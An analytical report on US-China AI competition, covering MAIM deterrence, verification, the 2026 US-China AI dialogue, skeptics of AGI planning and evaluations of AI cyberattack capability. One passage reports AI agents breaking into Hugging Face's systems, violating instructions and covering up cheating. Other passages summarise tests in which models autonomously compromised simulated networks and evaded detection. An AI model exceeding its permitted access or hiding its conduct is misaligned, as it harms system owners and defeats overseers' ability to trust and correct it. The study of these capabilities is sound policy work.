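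The third part is competitiveness. The United States would build more chips at home because it depends on factories in Taiwan that a war could destroy. It would also secure its own supply of military drones and make it easier for foreign AI researchers to immigrate. The paper therefore accepts rivalry with China over who uses AI best, and objects only to seeking permanent dominance.

The second and third parts would be useful even if MAIM failed. But the second part conflicts with MAIM to some extent, because many of the defenses that stop a thief from copying model weights also stop a saboteur from corrupting them. A data center could protect its weights and leave its cooling plant exposed to sabotage, but no company would want to do that.

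### Differences from nuclear deterrence

The paper modeled MAIM on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Nuclear retaliation would follow an unmistakable attack, but a state acting under MAIM would respond to research inside its rival's own borders, before any attack. MAIM therefore has more in common with Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor than with nuclear retaliation.

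Nuclear deterrence also became more stable when both sides protected their missiles, whereas MAIM needs AI projects to stay vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sympathetic to deterrence, warns that if developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, which would harden and disperse AI infrastructure, would therefore weaken MAIM. The Security Level 5 protections that supporters of an American lead want would also weaken it.

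Mueller had already criticized MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), RAND's response to the paper. One of the three later restated their main objection in a RAND essay. He called MAIM useful and thought-provoking, but said the basic threat "just isn't credible" because neither country could carry out the necessary attack without nuclear weapons.

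This objection is convincing for the most aggressive measures but less so for covert sabotage. Most analysts believe that the United States and Israel used the Stuxnet computer worm to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and no war followed. But Stuxnet only delayed Iran's nuclear program, and *Against racing to AGI* similarly predicts that deterrence would slow AI development, not halt it permanently.

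Critics also point out that MAIM has no clear red line. A nuclear launch is a distinct event, but AI companies train new models all the time, and almost any of them could be a step toward superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that a government threatening sabotage can demand to inspect a suspicious data center, and so distinguish a bid for sole control from an ordinary commercial project. Inspectors would still need an agreed test for telling the two apart. Even a ban on fully automated AI research would not draw a clear line, because companies automate their research gradually.

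If a project is hidden or spread over many sites, a rival may miss it or fail to stop it. A government might also attack before its rival had finished protecting the project, as with Rideout. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in the Perry World House and RAND papers by Kreps and colleagues that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its deterrent.

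Hendrycks and Khoja respond to critics of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to add stabilizing measures. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, also recommends that governments develop more ways to disable AI projects by cyberattack, to make missile strikes less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is a good reason to set up hotlines and discuss escalation, but it doesn't show that deterrence would hold, because a government with a strong motive for sabotage could still misjudge when to use it.

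By contrast, Mueller's chapter in the Perry World House collection is about how to prevent attacks on AI projects. A government can protect its facilities so that an attack would fail, threaten retaliation, or reassure its rival, for example by sharing technology. Retaliation is the hardest to rely on, because a victim of covert sabotage may not know whom to punish. Reassurance works even on a rival whose fears are mistaken.

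### A game of racing and restraint

Game theory can show when restraint would be in each country's own interest. In a paper for RAND, Philip Root models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. At the end, he adds the cumulative risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. The following game illustrates that change in a simpler form, with invented payoffs.

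Two countries each choose to race or hold back. If there is no risk of catastrophe, each gets a payoff of 6 when both hold back and 4 when both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Racing is better whatever the other country does (8 instead of 6, or 4 instead of 2), so both race and end up with 4.

Now suppose that racing could cause a catastrophe that would lower each country's payoff by 20, whichever country caused it. If one country races, the chance of catastrophe is 15%, which lowers both countries' expected payoffs by 3. If both race, the chance is higher.

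| | No risk | 30% risk if both race | 20% risk if both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races | Racer 8, other 2 | Racer 5, other -1 | Racer 5, other -1 |
| Both race | 4 each | -2 each | 0 each |
| Stable outcome | Both race | Both hold back | Either both hold back or both race |

With a 30% risk, each country would lose 1 by racing, whether its rival races or holds back. Restraint is therefore the better choice for each, even if neither trusts the other.

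With a 20% risk, one country racing already creates most of the danger, so a second racer adds little. Each country prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. With these payoffs, a government should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival is doing the same. Verification can therefore determine whether both countries hold back or both race, even though neither wants to cheat on a partner that keeps its word.

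Both results depend on how large the governments think the risk is. If leaders believed that one country racing alone had less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, they would race even against a rival that held back. A government confident in its own engineers could easily believe the risk is that low.

The first column also helps to explain the dispute over MAIM. If sabotage would cut a lone racer's payoff from 8 to 3, racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of sabotage exceeds 40%. But if sabotage would lead to a war that left the attacker with 1, the attacker would rather come second and accept 2, so its threat is not credible. The threat becomes credible if coming second to a superintelligent rival would be worth less than 1, which is the first of the IAPS premises. James Fearon argues in his Perry World House paper that AGI would not remove the protection that nuclear weapons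 give a country against invasion, which is a reason to doubt that premise.

The other assumption in the game is that racing makes a catastrophe more likely. Brundage agrees, because competition leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security, and he says companies already do. The consequences of cutting corners get worse as systems become more capable. He forecast that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable work done on a computer.

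Sarah Kreps sees more danger in a long period before AGI, when governments might miscalculate because they don't know what their rivals have. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could shorten that period and give everyone the same understanding of the risks, and that AGI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. Her argument depends on transparency, which a race discourages because a company or country that reveals its progress helps its competitors. Brundage's worry about speed seems better founded for that reason, although Kreps is right that slowing down would not by itself show governments what their rivals were doing.

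### What an agreement could limit and check

Restraint would be easier to sustain if each country could verify the other's compliance. An agreement could limit the computing power used to train a model, the number of advanced chips in one place, or AI research done by AI without people. Computing power is the easiest to measure because it depends on physical equipment.

Suppose the two governments banned training runs of more than a billion billion billion operations, and each chip could do 400 trillion useful operations a second. A site with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about nine and a half months, while one with 10,000 would take almost eight years. Inspectors could therefore ignore small computers and concentrate on large sites. They would check the chips they counted against chipmakers' sales records, examine records of how the machines were used, and investigate any missing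 chips.

The limit would weaken as algorithms improved. If efficiency tripled every year, the rate Aschenbrenner used, the same result would take a ninth of the computing power after two years. The site with 10,000 chips could then do the forbidden work in less than a year, so the governments would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting smaller sites. Sales records would also become less useful if American companies supplied fewer of China's chips. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build up its own chip industry (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

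Checking what the chips are doing is harder than counting them. In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that AI falls into an arms control "dead zone". Nuclear technology has relatively few uses, and inspectors can see its facilities. But civilian and military AI are closely connected and often work the same way, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets.

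Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, through watermarks that others can verify, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set and enforce the standards. Companies that joined could charge governments more, keep access to valuable markets and get public help with the cost of compliance. Brundage also wants common standards, verification and incentives.

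The incentives make the cartel more realistic than a universal treaty, but it would address a different danger from the one behind MAIM. A commercial laboratory could build a superintelligent system that was labelled civilian and that nobody had designed for military use. An agreement to prevent that would still need limits on the most advanced research, with inspections that neither government has accepted.

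### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI risks but not to limit AI development. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, when China also objected to American restrictions on its AI sector, as 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева* reported. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control decisions to fire nuclear weapons. Little more followed until May 2026, when Xi and President Trump agreed to start a new dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent, who leads it for the United States, said one aim was to keep advanced models from "non-state actors", which is close to the nonproliferation that Root's model supports.

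The first session took place in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington, and their governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold another exchange by November. The United States called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only the systems that worry Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

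The White House announcement of an AI incident channel with China did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information the governments would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents before agreeing on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan expects the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

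Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the November US-China dialogue on AI could define a major risk and set deadlines for reporting incidents. It also called for consequences if a side failed to report. Those terms would make a hotline more like an agreement, although reporting accidents is a much smaller commitment than accepting limits.

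On November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks, and Bessent described no way of checking it. An outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

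Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Days before the meeting, his administration had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips.

On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described the exchange due by November as still to come that month. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed it for the 27th. Both reports came out before that date, so they don't show whether the exchange took place.

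## The case against planning around AGI

Hedging, racing and deterrence are rival strategies, but their supporters all plan around the arrival of AGI. Some political scientists and computer scientists think this is a mistake, and they make three independent arguments. The first is that countries gain power by adopting a technology widely, so it matters little who invents it. The second is that AI will take decades to spread through institutions, as electricity did. The third is that talk of a race to AGI creates the rivalry it describes.

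Many of the critics also distrust the term "AGI." Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that its definitions vary widely. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold, according to the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary of their essay. A contingency plan needs such a threshold as its trigger.

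### Power from adoption

The political scientist Michael Horowitz made the military version of the adoption argument in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argued that the spread of a military innovation depends mainly on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganize to use it. A navy that can afford aircraft carriers still has to train pilots, change its tactics and promote officers who believe in carriers.

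In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's economy gains most in the long run from the diffusion of a technology with uses in almost every industry, even if a rival dominates the newest industry. Ding uses "diffusion" to mean the widespread adoption of new technologies, as Culbreth (2026) notes in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*. In the 1980s, for example, Japan led the world in parts of the electronics industry, but American businesses put computers to wider use, and Japan never overtook the United States.

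Horowitz and Lauren Kahn applied this reasoning to AGI in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a Foreign Affairs article of September 2025. They expect competition with China over AI to last a generation and think Washington should worry more about using the AI it has than about "speculative potential." They want the government to train its employees, modernize its computers and data, and spend billions of dollars on procurement, especially for the Pentagon. The obstacles they describe are mostly organizational. They cite industry surveys that found 88% of AI pilot projects never reach production.

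The adoption argument is strongest for capabilities that take a long time to put to use. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies develop a capability a year before Chinese ones, but the US armed forces take six years to put it into service and China's take four. China's forces would have it a year earlier. If the capability were instead a cyberweapon that one small unit in either country could use within three months, the United States would keep its one-year lead.

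RAND already accepts much of this case. Mitre cited Horowitz's 2010 book when he told senators, as part of his second problem, that adopting a technology matters more than making the breakthrough. A RAND paper on resilience also says that a lasting strategy depends less on how developers build models than on how people deploy them. Horowitz, Mitre and Predd edited the Perry World House papers on the AGI race together. The two sides disagree mainly over priorities. Mitre lists systemic shifts as one of five problems, alongside wonder weapons, whereas Horowitz and Kahn would put adoption first when allocating money and attention.

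### The combustion engine as a test

Horowitz and Kahn support their argument with the history of the combustion engine. The German engineer Nicolaus Otto built the modern version in 1876, but his invention did not give Germany dominance of the car industry. Otto could not keep others from building on his work, and a German court revoked his main patent in 1886. Companies in several countries spent decades improving the engine before cars became common.

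The most prominent early leader was an American company, Ford, whose advantage was in production rather than in the engine itself. In 1913, 37 years after Otto's breakthrough, Ford's moving assembly line cut the time needed to assemble a Model T from about 12 hours to an hour and a half.

The engine's military history is similar. Britain first used tanks in battle in 1916, well ahead of Germany. But in 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks with no more tanks than France and its allies had. The German army had concentrated its tanks in a few divisions, fitted them with radios and trained their crews to work with aircraft.

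This case supports the adoption argument well, but only because rivals could copy the engine and its owners needed factories, roads, fuel and new kinds of army unit before it changed the balance of power. The atomic bomb also needed huge factories and a special bomber unit, but the United States had both ready before the first test. It used the bomb in war three weeks later, and the Soviet Union took another four years to build its own. Some inventions give their first owner an immediate advantage, although even the bomb did not give the United States lasting control over its rival.

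AGI might also shorten the adoption process, though some delays would remain for as long as people ran armies. AGI systems doing the work of a million capable programmers could rewrite an army's software in months, but they could not make its generals trust the result, change how it promotes officers or persuade a legislature to close an obsolete base.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on how quickly AI will change the world rather than which country will gain from it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, and they think people can and should stay in control of it.

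Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process from invention to social adaptation into stages, which Narayanan illustrates with programming in a set of slides. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Some people start using the product to make simple apps, and eventually society adapts to it. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and a better model removes only some of them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion essay of September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernizing it.

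If this is right, governments will have time to see most effects coming and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, as RAND does, but they warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They also doubt that one of Mitre's possible wonder weapons could exist, a tool that tells a government which threats its rival would give in to. Such a tool would have to forecast geopolitical events much better than trained teams of people can. They think AI will not do so, because huge amounts of calculation do not improve forecasting the way they improve chess.

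The thesis is hard to test. The guide says that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change readers' view of it, because the delay comes from society and not from the models. That follows from the argument, but it means only years of evidence on how people use AI could refute the thesis. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but objects that this does not make AI similar to earlier technologies. A government could see ten years of slow adoption and still face unprecedented effects later.

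### How talk of a race could create one

The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM with two others that March, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win "the AI war". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that AI companies promoted this idea because it served their interests. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that the promise of imminent AGI makes the industry's present course look inevitable. The industry's commercial interest in these claims is a reason to ask for other evidence, though it does not make them false.

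The danger comes from a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to make itself safer make another feel less safe. If American talk of a race pushed Chinese leaders who had cared mostly about AI adoption to start a large AGI program, American officials could cite the program as proof that China had been racing all along. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but fears that a strategy built on the idea of one decisive race could do more harm than the threat it addresses. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, criticizes the Trump administration's 2025 action plan for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

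A mistaken fear of falling behind has contributed to an arms race before. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but it went on to build about a thousand long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union then built up its own force. The belief in a gap was not the only cause of the American buildup, but it made a large program much easier to justify.

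The evidence is thinner for AI. Beijing has given AGI a higher priority since American politicians began talking about a race, which fits the argument. But AI's visible advances would have interested Chinese leaders anyway, as Aschenbrenner argued, and Beijing was subsidizing its chip industry before Washington was discussing AGI. Talk of a race has probably added to a rivalry that already existed.

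Much of this argument also appears in Mitre's fifth problem, that beliefs about AGI could cause a war even if they are wrong. Planners should therefore be careful about how they describe their work. A published plan for achieving permanent dominance gives Chinese leaders far more to fear than one for containing an escaped AI system. Some prominent supporters of AGI planning have moderated their language. *The twilight of tech unilateralism* reports that Eric Schmidt, another of the people who proposed MAIM, later co-wrote a New York Times article arguing that the United States should stop obsessing over AGI.

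### The planners' reply that preparation is cheap

Planners can accept most of the skeptics' case and still want a plan. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for keeping governments' options open, assumes only that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution is a real possibility within ten years, that its effects are very uncertain, and that some government oversight will eventually be needed. On those assumptions, the case for cheap preparation holds even if the skeptics are probably right.

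The skeptics give some support to contingency planning for AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they are describing what they see as the median outcome, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale". Contingency plans are meant for outcomes far from the median. Horowitz and Kahn say that officials should not stop thinking about AGI. They object to racing toward it at the expense of AI adoption, and the fact that writing plans takes few resources does not justify that policy.

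Preparing for AGI also takes up scarce experts' time, which budgets don't show. Few officials understand AI well enough to write a plan, and the Pentagon needs the same people to get ordinary AI into service. This is a good reason to keep the planning staff small, but a weak reason to have no plan.

### The events of 2026

The planners also reply that AI advanced faster in 2026 than many skeptics had expected. In September 2025, Horowitz and Kahn wrote that the best models still had many of the weaknesses of 2022 models, including shallow reasoning, and that progress would probably be gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors.

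In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of research at Anthropic. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, the study found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that METR guessed AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

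Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the study shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Doubling the speed of research also doesn't mean that research will keep accelerating by itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculated in September that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but he acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Even so, the claim that AI is "nowhere close" to self-sustaining improvement is harder to defend than it was in 2025.

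Narayanan and Kapoor's guide says that keeping AI under control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". One incident bearing on this claim occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is skeptical of predictions of an AI apocalypse, sees little sign that the agents had a will of their own but notes that they violated instructions and covered up cheating. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reports that researchers considered the attack noisy and stoppable. Their assessment supports the view that ordinary security measures can work, but the break-in shows that a leading company did not apply them well enough.

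None of this refutes the claim that AI spreads slowly through the economy. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked in May whether AI was a normal technology, and agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs because American unemployment was below 5% and economic growth was about average. Faster models also don't settle whether adoption or invention gives a country more power. The events don't bear on the claim about talk of an AI race either, except that more alarming demonstrations may make such talk more common.

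Thompson disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about danger, and argued that AI's unpredictable new abilities justified extraordinary government powers. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that month, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They base their case on resilience instead. They argue that AI is harder to restrict than nuclear weapons because it has no equivalent of enriched uranium and rivals can match the best models within months. They estimate that restrictions provide a few months' delay, and say governments should use that time to strengthen defenses. This is close to RAND's advice, though they reach it without assuming that AGI is coming.

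Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their view of AI and work. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from June titled "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't". An August essay has a more guarded title, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

In September Narayanan responded to a chart from Anthropic on the automation of its research. He wrote that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, and that software companies whose AI writes nearly all their code still need people and have seen only moderate gains in speed. He did not think the chart showed an approaching intelligence explosion. But he wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement could break the balance that keeps people in control, and that regulators would do better to target it than superintelligence or computing power. A year earlier he and Kapoor had treated self-improvement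 as barely worth discussing. For planners, too, a company letting AI develop its successors without human oversight would be a more usable trigger than the arrival of AGI, provided someone outside the company could see it happening.

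## Whether the first AGI would give a decisive military advantage

The skeptics' argument about adoption is weakest for a weapon that one small unit could use within months of its invention. If AGI supplied such a weapon, and the weapon could defeat a nuclear power, the case for getting there first would be much better than they allow. Discussions of this possibility often run together three claims:

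- AGI would be militarily useful. For this to be true, armed forces need only have work that AI can do better or more cheaply, such as finding software flaws or sorting satellite images.
- The first country to have AGI would gain a large edge. Its rivals would also have to lack anything comparable for a while, and it would have to put AGI to military use in that time.
- The edge would be decisive and lasting. The leader would have to be able to defeat a major rival, or force it to give in, at a cost the leader could accept. It would also have to do this before the rival caught up, or stop the rival from catching up.

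Hardly anyone disputes that AGI would be militarily useful, since weaker AI already is. To be a wonder weapon in RAND's sense, it would have to give a decisive advantage, which is much harder to get against Russia or China because the country leading in AGI would have to prevent nuclear retaliation.

### Cyber capabilities in 2026

The leading candidate for a decisive weapon is the disabling first cyber strike that Mitre describes. Some of the best public evidence on it comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

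In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed a test involving industrial equipment.

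These networks were easy targets because the attacker started with access, nobody was defending them, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder test, "Zero Energy", with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved it in every run they completed.

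| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weak defenses) | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial equipment) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
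| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows password protection, and no security team was watching. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal services directly. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

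OpenAI had already classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity in September, the first model it had put at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
- The model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

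OpenAI's evidence included attacks on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, in which Astra found unknown flaws and combined them to take control. Irregular, a company that tested the model with OpenAI, was more cautious. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none at the highest difficulty level, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

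OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". Either way, the "Critical" label is good evidence that AI can find dangerous flaws in widely used software, but it is not an assessment of whether AI could disable a country's armed forces.

### From a company network to a nuclear arsenal

To stop a nuclear power from retaliating, an attacker would first have to get into its command networks. These are usually separate from the internet, and much of their software is not on sale, so the attacker could not buy a copy to practice on. Getting in might take a spy, a bribed supplier or a component tampered with before delivery.

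The attacker would then have to stay hidden, perhaps for months, while it gained access to everything it needed. AI has improved less at this. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws, but in Irregular's tests of evading detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%. Getting caught half the time matters less to a criminal, who can try another company, than to a government, which could start a crisis before it was ready if it were caught even once inside a rival's nuclear command network.

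The attack would also have to work almost everywhere at once. Twelve successes in twelve runs would not show that it could, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would do as well about one time in twenty. If a country had ten separate networks that the attacker had to disable, a 78% chance on each would give only an 8% chance of disabling all ten. Even a 99% chance on each would leave roughly a 10% risk that at least one survived.

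This calculation treats the ten attacks as independent. If all ten networks shared a flaw, an attacker who found it could break into all of them, and the odds of success would be much better. But defenders who found one break-in would know to check the other nine networks.

Disabling a nuclear power's command networks would leave its weapons intact. Nuclear powers have long planned for the loss of their headquarters. Britain's prime minister, for example, writes letters telling the commanders of its missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and a crew can follow those orders without a working network in London. An attack that only partly succeeded could be worse than no attack, because leaders who saw their command systems failing might conclude that nuclear missiles were on the way.

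A more capable AI might get into closed networks and hide there far better than the models of 2026. That possibility weakens the doubts about access and detection, but network access would do little against a submarine that can fire without the network. The attacker would still have to find the submarine and sink it.

### Finding submarines

AI could help find submarines by picking out faint sounds from ocean noise, or by combining sonar with satellite images and records of past patrols, but it cannot recover a sound that no sensor detected.

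Suppose a navy loses contact with a submarine moving at 5 knots. A day later, the submarine could be anywhere within 120 nautical miles, and after five days anywhere within 600. If a floating sonar can hear the submarine from 5 nautical miles away, the navy would need at least 576 sonars to cover the area after one day and 14,400 after five. An AI that doubled the sonar's range would reduce these numbers to 144 and 3,600. (The speed and ranges are only illustrative.)

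This would be a big improvement, and the navy might not need to cover the whole area if AI could also guess where the submarine was going. But someone would still have to build the sonars, put them in the right waters and keep them working. The navy would then need ships, aircraft or missiles close enough to sink every submarine on patrol at about the same time, before any could fire.

AGI could speed up some of this by designing better sensors and running the factories that make them. But equipment on this scale would take time to build and be hard to hide, so the rival could respond with quieter submarines, decoys or more mobile missiles on land. The rival could also use its own AI to plan less predictable patrols.

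### How long a lead lasts

A lead of a few months is not enough if preparing a decisive strike takes years. The best 2026 estimates of the lead come from comparing closed models, which only their developers can run, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, but on long attacks it matched a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 on long attacks, but a full-length run cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for the closed models it was tested against.

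Other estimates are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months for AI in general, based on outside data. Help Net Security reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, citing AISI, puts the gap at four to six months and expects open-weight models with Astra's cyber skills to appear during 2027.

These figures are only a rough guide to a military lead. They compare release dates, but a developer has a model before releasing it, and its government could get early access. A Chinese company could also have better models than the ones it publishes. AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that closed models had made since April.

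Even a short lead can matter. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a developer with a lead of four to seven months could complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. On some tasks, even a modest gain can decide whether a model succeeds or fails. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on "The Last Ones" in July, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. It then failed every attempt at "Zero Energy", which OpenAI's next flagship solved in every completed run.

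A head start of a few months could give the leader a large edge in cyber espionage, or let it break into thousands of poorly defended companies. This is good evidence for a large edge but much weaker evidence for a decisive one, because the leader would have only those few months to get into closed military networks and find its rivals' submarines.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical test of a decisive lead is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. That lead was much longer than any current estimate of a lead in AI, and the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

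The nuclear monopoly still did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. An airlift of food and coal defeated the blockade after almost a year.

The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948, too few to be sure of defeating a country as large as the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe, and few Americans wanted another war. American intelligence also overestimated how long the monopoly would last, judging 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, which came in 1949.

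AGI would be easier to multiply than the atomic bomb was, which favors the leader. Each early bomb needed scarce uranium or plutonium, whereas a developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost and run as many copies as its computers allow. A country with AGI might therefore build up its strength much faster than the United States did after 1945. But it would face rivals that already had nuclear weapons, and it would probably have less time than the United States had.

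The United States' four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb gave it a large but not decisive advantage. It made American promises to defend Western Europe more believable when the Soviet army was much larger.

### What a longer lead would require

People who expect a lasting lead usually argue that AI will speed up its own development. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI doubles the speed of its research. Six months later, it will have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace while its rival made six months' worth, so the gap in capability will have doubled. But the rival will then have reached the level at which the leader's research sped up. If its research speeds up in the same way, it will reach each later level six months after the leader.

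Faster research makes a lead larger, but the lead lasts longer only if the rival cannot speed up its own research in the same way. A shortage of advanced chips might stop the rival, since AI systems that do research need those chips to run. The leader would also have to prevent theft and perhaps keep its best models private, so that rivals could not learn from using them. But keeping them private would reduce its revenue and stop the rest of the economy from adopting them.

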